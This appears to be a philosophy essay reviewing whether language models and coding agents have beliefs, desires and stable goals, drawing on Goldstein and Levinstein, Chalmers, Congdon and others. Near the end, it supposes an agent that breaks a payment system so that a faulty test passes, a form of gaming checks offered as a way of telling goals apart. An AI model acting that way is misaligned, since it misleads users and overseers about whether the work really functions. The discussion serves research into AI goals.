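- The relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with examples of how to describe the 1's position. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, the model could also describe southerly and westerly positions.
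- A process of selection gave the states their job, as teleosemantics requires. Mutations in evolution are random and the changes in training are not, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters to the theory.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures. Some models that had learned "A is B" couldn't use "B is A". Others found routes through a city well although their internal map of it was incoherent. Models of GPT-4o's generation failed on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but depend on context in complicated ways.

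Their evidence comes from many different systems, including a network that only does clock arithmetic. This makes it likely that such systems can represent things, but it is weaker evidence that any one state in a chatbot, such as one about the museum's opening hours, meets all five conditions.

A common objection is that a model trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people sending messages. One of these people invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think that the octopus can't understand the description, because it has encountered only the messages. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what to say about the octopus, but point out that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do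 about things too small to see.

A 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues gives this reply some support. They trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks received only the sequences, yet their activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state. Many current models also take images as input, so the simple form of the objection no longer applies to them.

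### From representing to wanting

To have desires, a system must represent the world and be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. A road atlas represents a country but has no desires, because it isn't disposed to act. A chatbot mostly produces text, but producing text can be a way of acting. A person who could only type could still order groceries, start a business or ruin someone's reputation.

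Goldstein and Levinstein's first evidence about action comes from economists' games. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers to share money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Mei and colleagues (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT play both roles. After playing the responder, the older version tended to offer more as proposer, while the newer version, ChatGPT-4, offered the same as before. But after playing the proposer, ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory when dealing with other agents.

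Playing one role clearly affected the models' choices in the other. A person who offers more after playing the responder might have realised that responders reject low offers, or she might be copying the last number she saw. One could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that this responder will accept any offer. A model that had raised its offer only to avoid rejection should then lower it. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

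Coding agents provide better evidence. These are language models with access to tools such as a file system and a code editor. They break a large job into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write a plan and then follow it. An interpretationist can easily describe this behavior in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the plan.

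One of the three complications Goldstein and Levinstein see is that the agent gets its goals from the user. This doesn't seem very serious, since an accountant can want to finish a tax return that her boss assigned her. Another is that many agents remember nothing from earlier sessions, so they never build up lasting beliefs. But a person with severe amnesia can still want tea and put the kettle on.

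Millière raised a more serious complication in 2025, arguing that current training methods give models only shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. The original training text, the fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what the agent does, and none clearly takes priority. The agent might then have competing tendencies rather than the set of desires we expected.

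This is part of a wider problem of instability, in which a slight change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they offer two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, such as one that wants to write a poem and another that wants to win at chess. Or perhaps there is a single agent with one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and it says different things to different people because it often says things it doesn't believe.

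The second reply becomes empty if we count whatever a model says as an attempt to please, because the goal then fits any behavior and so predicts nothing. A utility function that rewards a robot for each of its own twitches has much the same problem. To be useful, the reply would have to predict something surprising, for example that the model will give opposite answers to two users whose preferences differ, even when both ask for the truth.

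### What has the beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, develops an idea similar to the first reply. He gets many emails from people who have talked to a chatbot for weeks and believe that a new being has emerged from their conversations. He wants to identify what these people are talking to without first deciding whether it has a mind.

Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" as a more neutral term than "belief". A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour, using a suitable scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes *p* (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Quasi-desires are defined the same way. Interpretationists would say that this is what belief is, whereas Chalmers's "quasi-interpretivism" only names the state. If a model quasi-desires to solve a puzzle and quasi-believes that a certain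 step will help, we can expect it to take that step, whatever we think about its mind.

He then considers four things that could have these states:

- The model could have them. But a model is a set of weights, and numbers do nothing until a computer runs them.
- The hardware running the model could have them. But one machine serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another between messages.
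- A "virtual instance" could have them, meaning a single running copy of the model that several machines support in turn. But the provider can switch to another model halfway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
- A "thread" could have them. This is a series of running instances, each of which receives the record of the conversation so far from the one before.

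Chalmers prefers the thread because its parts are connected by something like memory, and he is sympathetic to the view that memory and other psychological connections make someone the same person over time. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this kind of entity to an online shopping basket, which is stored and displayed by machines around the world but is still a real thing that we can fill and empty.

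The proposal also helps with the worry that a model can't have beliefs because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state isn't a belief unless its owner can change it in response to strong evidence against it. The thread can meet this condition even if the weights can't, because new evidence becomes part of the conversation. If a user says that the museum now opens on Mondays, the rest of the plan can take this into account.

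Congdon accepts that threads are probably the right answer but thinks that "quasi-" hides the interesting question. The early chatbot ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing, yet it seems different in kind from a current model. Chalmers agrees that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, including a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat. Critics of interpretationism object that it attributes beliefs too easily in the same way. Chalmers avoids this objection only because he no longer claims that these states are beliefs.

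As with the thermostat, attributing a desire to ELIZA adds nothing for anyone who knows its few rules. By contrast, nobody can predict a coding agent's next hour of work by calculating from its weights by hand, but someone who knows what the user asked for and what the agent has read can make a reasonable guess.

Congdon also objects that quasi-beliefs depend too much on context. A user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once by telling it to play a villain, or make the previous conversational partner seem to vanish by telling it to act as a Python interpreter. He prefers to say that models predict and steer. Chalmers responds to worries about instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and that we shouldn't attribute quasi-beliefs where behaviour is inconsistent.

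A model that plays a villain has to keep most of its quasi-beliefs, so role-play is less of a problem for attributing them than it looks. A villain's plan to rob a bank in Paris still depends on Paris being in France and on the trains running on their usual days. The role mainly changes what the model says it values.

Saying that an agent "quasi-believes" something can hide differences in how it behaves across contexts. Suppose an agent says that a file is in the "drafts" folder, opens "archive" when it needs the file, and then says "drafts" again. One person might say it quasi-believes the file is in "drafts", and another that it quasi-believes the file is in "archive". The first description predicts only what the agent says, and the second only which folder it opens. Anyone who attributes a quasi-belief should therefore say which situations it covers and check whether the agent's words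 and actions agree in them.

### Playing a part, or passing on other people's words

The chatbot's changes of persona suggest instead that it may be playing a character, and that its apparent beliefs and desires belong to that character in the way that ambition belongs to Macbeth. Shanahan and colleagues defended this kind of description in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023).

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) shows how training on text could lead a model to represent a writer's beliefs and desires. The people who wrote the training text believed and wanted different things, so a model can predict a document better if it picks up what sort of person wrote it. The model itself doesn't start out committed to any particular beliefs. Given a letter that begins "The new bridge is a", it might give "triumph" and "disgrace" similar probabilities. If the software happens to pick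 "disgrace", the rest of the letter will sound like someone who hates the bridge. From then on, the text limits what its imaginary author can believe and want.

Playing some roles requires actually doing what the character does. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't want to kill anyone, but someone who plays a chess champion and keeps beating real opponents must find good moves. Similarly, if a model plays a careful bookkeeper and corrects real errors in real accounts, the bookkeeper's aims predict what it will do next. Knowing that the model is role-playing tells us where the aims came from, and perhaps how easily a new prompt could replace them, but it doesn't rule out that something is pursuing them now.

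The comparison with actors is also misleading in one way, because a language model might have no performer behind its characters. An actor playing a doctor has beliefs and desires of her own, so if someone in the audience collapses, she drops the part and calls an ambulance. Fine-tuning could have given the model some fairly constant tendencies, or there could be only another character beneath the assigned ones. Tests would have to look for aims that stay the same when the model is assigned characters with opposite goals.

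Another sceptical explanation is that models pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. The sentences mean something because people gave them meaning, so we need not suppose that the model believes them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can still get its meaning from the human sentences the model learned from.

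Lederman and Mahowald think the view that a model's words inherit their reference from earlier authors has more trouble with new names. Suppose a model finds an unexplained group of customers in a company's sales records and calls them "the Tuesday people" throughout its analysis. No earlier author used the phrase for that group, so the name can't have inherited this reference. The natural explanation is that the model introduced the name to refer to them. They suggest that interpretationism could account for the intention this requires, though they don't claim that the model is conscious.

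The model can write the name in its own notes and later use the notes to pick out the same customers before any person has seen the name. A defender of the library view could say that the name refers to the customers only because the people who read the analysis use it for them, but this explanation works only if somebody reads the analysis.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think we should start by taking appearances seriously. If we had exchanged letters with a stranger for years and found the stranger coherent and interested, we would conclude that they had a mind. It would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion only because the stranger turned out to be a machine, though we could still withdraw it if we found a good reason to. Grzankowski and colleagues examine two kinds of reason and find neither decisive.

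Language models sometimes succeed at a task and then fail at a slightly different version, which suggests that they may have memorised the answers. But some failures have other causes. Models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they received the word as a few tokens and not as ten letters. This is closer to a problem with perceiving the letters than with counting them. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

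The other kind of reason is that we can explain the behaviour by its causal history, usually as imitation of human text, without mentioning beliefs. This explanation does weaken the comparison with the stranger's letters, because developers trained chatbots on a great deal of human writing and would expect them to sound like people with minds. But children also learn to talk by imitating people with minds, and a causal history can explain how a system got its beliefs as well as why it merely seems to have them.

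Grzankowski and colleagues think ordinary practice gives us a defeasible reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these in undemanding terms. They think we should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Searle would reject this distinction because he thinks there is no undemanding kind of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) also finds that many theories of belief and desire allow language agents to have them. Psychofunctionalism, which takes the roles of belief and desire from scientific psychology, might be an exception because the inner workings of these agents are so unlike ours.

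### Reading attitudes from the inside

Goldstein and Levinstein expect inner evidence to become more informative, since researchers have complete access to a model's activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says researchers should look for the propositions a model represents and its attitudes toward them. Finding concepts isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the attitude, since a system that represents a war might believe that there is one, fear it, or have it as a goal.

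Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log might be infinitely long, since anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, in a sense, that it is raining or snowing, and so on. He suggests recording only the attitudes that are active, or the most important ones. The log can include generalised attitudes, such as a thermostat's goal, so using it doesn't require settling whether the system has a mind.

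Current methods are a long way from this. In a 2022 experiment, Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which of them brought "Paris" back. This showed that a middle layer was important, and by changing that layer they could make the model answer "Rome" instead. The changed model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

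This looks like changing a belief, but the edited model didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower" when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, and the change depended on the wording. Chalmers also points out that the method deals with one fact at a time, which the researchers must choose beforehand, and that it doesn't distinguish beliefs from goals. Probes have a similar limitation, though later researchers have combined them to read short lists of facts, such as who lives in which country.

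*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that inferring attitudes from a model's inner states is too fragile. One example is the search for a state that marks statements as true. Early probes seemed to find one, but they had been trained on affirmative sentences and failed on sentences containing "not". Later work on larger models did better. One study found two relevant patterns, one for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negative. Even a probe that labels every sentence correctly might be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether experts widely believe the statement.

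The main worry is that quite different attitudes can look alike in a system's internal states. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial. She reasons from that claim, keeps her other claims consistent with it and acts on it, but she may not believe it. To find out whether she does, we would see whether she lends him money, or how she reacts to new evidence at home. Belief should stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance can vary with them. A probe that reads a model's activations in one kind of task can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

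A similar problem arises with intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find a representation of the planned last word before the model writes the line that ends with it. But other possible rhymes also influence the line, and some have taken this to show that the model isn't committed to its plan. Friedman and Duede reply that people who make plans often keep a second option open. Someone can be committed to catching the 8:15 and still choose a hotel near the bus station in case she misses it.

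They would therefore start with behaviour, varying the prompts, tools and earlier conversation. They want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and watched which utensils they chose. After the models debated an issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices often shifted.

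A shift in a language model's stated opinion can be a sign of belief as well as of instability. Someone who stops using plastic forks after reading a good argument against them is responding to reasons, as a believer should. If she would also have changed her mind after reading fifty unrelated pages about medieval bridges, we would wonder whether she had held an opinion at all. So it matters what kind of material causes the shift, and whether stronger evidence causes a larger one.

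Behaviour alone can also mislead, as with the agent whose internal map put its goal in the wrong place, so behavioural and internal evidence work best together. Researchers can change a state they take to be a belief and then check whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately across many tasks, with high and low stakes. Friedman and Duede don't oppose this, but they deny that internal evidence could provide most of the support for attributing beliefs and desires to a model.

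### Changing personas and long tasks

Much of the support for the instability objection came from short conversations, where a new prompt could produce a new personality. Current agents also do long tasks. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and says its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

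To write a program that would take a person two working days, a language model agent has to choose steps that fit together and return to the job after a detour. If it forgot what it was building every few minutes, or gave up when a test failed, it would hardly ever finish. Completing long tasks is therefore good evidence of a goal that lasts for a whole session, at least in an interpretationist's sense. Knowing what the user asked for helps us predict thousands of separate actions that we couldn't have predicted one by one.

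Attributing goals by functional structure fits well with Chalmers's threads, each of which is tied to a single conversation. A model may write as a pirate in one conversation and a lawyer in another, while a thread repairing a database keeps working on the repair. These differences between threads don't show that the model has no aims of its own, since a company can have aims even when its departments have different ones. But if we attribute the aim of repairing the database to the thread, we can't use the same evidence to show that the model has lasting aims across all its conversations.

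Some caution is warranted because METR's figure measures success, not goals. A model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, and it may fail because it has lost track of the goal or because the work is too hard. The horizon is given in hours of human work, so it doesn't measure how long the agent itself ran. An agent's notes and list of remaining steps may also be much of what keeps it working toward its goal. That needn't count against the agent having a goal, since people use lists too, but it means that someone could change the goal by editing a line in a file.

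As in CoinRun, success also doesn't show which goal the agent had. Suppose a user asks for a working payment system, and the agent finishes when all the tests pass. It may have wanted a working system, passing tests, or the user's approval. One could separate these goals by including a faulty test that only a broken payment system would pass. An agent that wants a working system should report the faulty test, while one that only wants passing tests should break the system to pass it.

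Researchers could directly test whether an agent's goal is stable by changing its persona partway through a task. They could let it repair a database for several hours, then tell it to write as a pirate, and check whether it still fixes the same faults in a sensible order. If it does, the change affected its style but not its goal. They could also make the new character dislike the project. If the agent then abandoned the work, its earlier goal would look more like part of a role. If it complained in character but kept repairing the database, the goal would be more stable than the character, though it might still only be the goal of following the user's original instructions.
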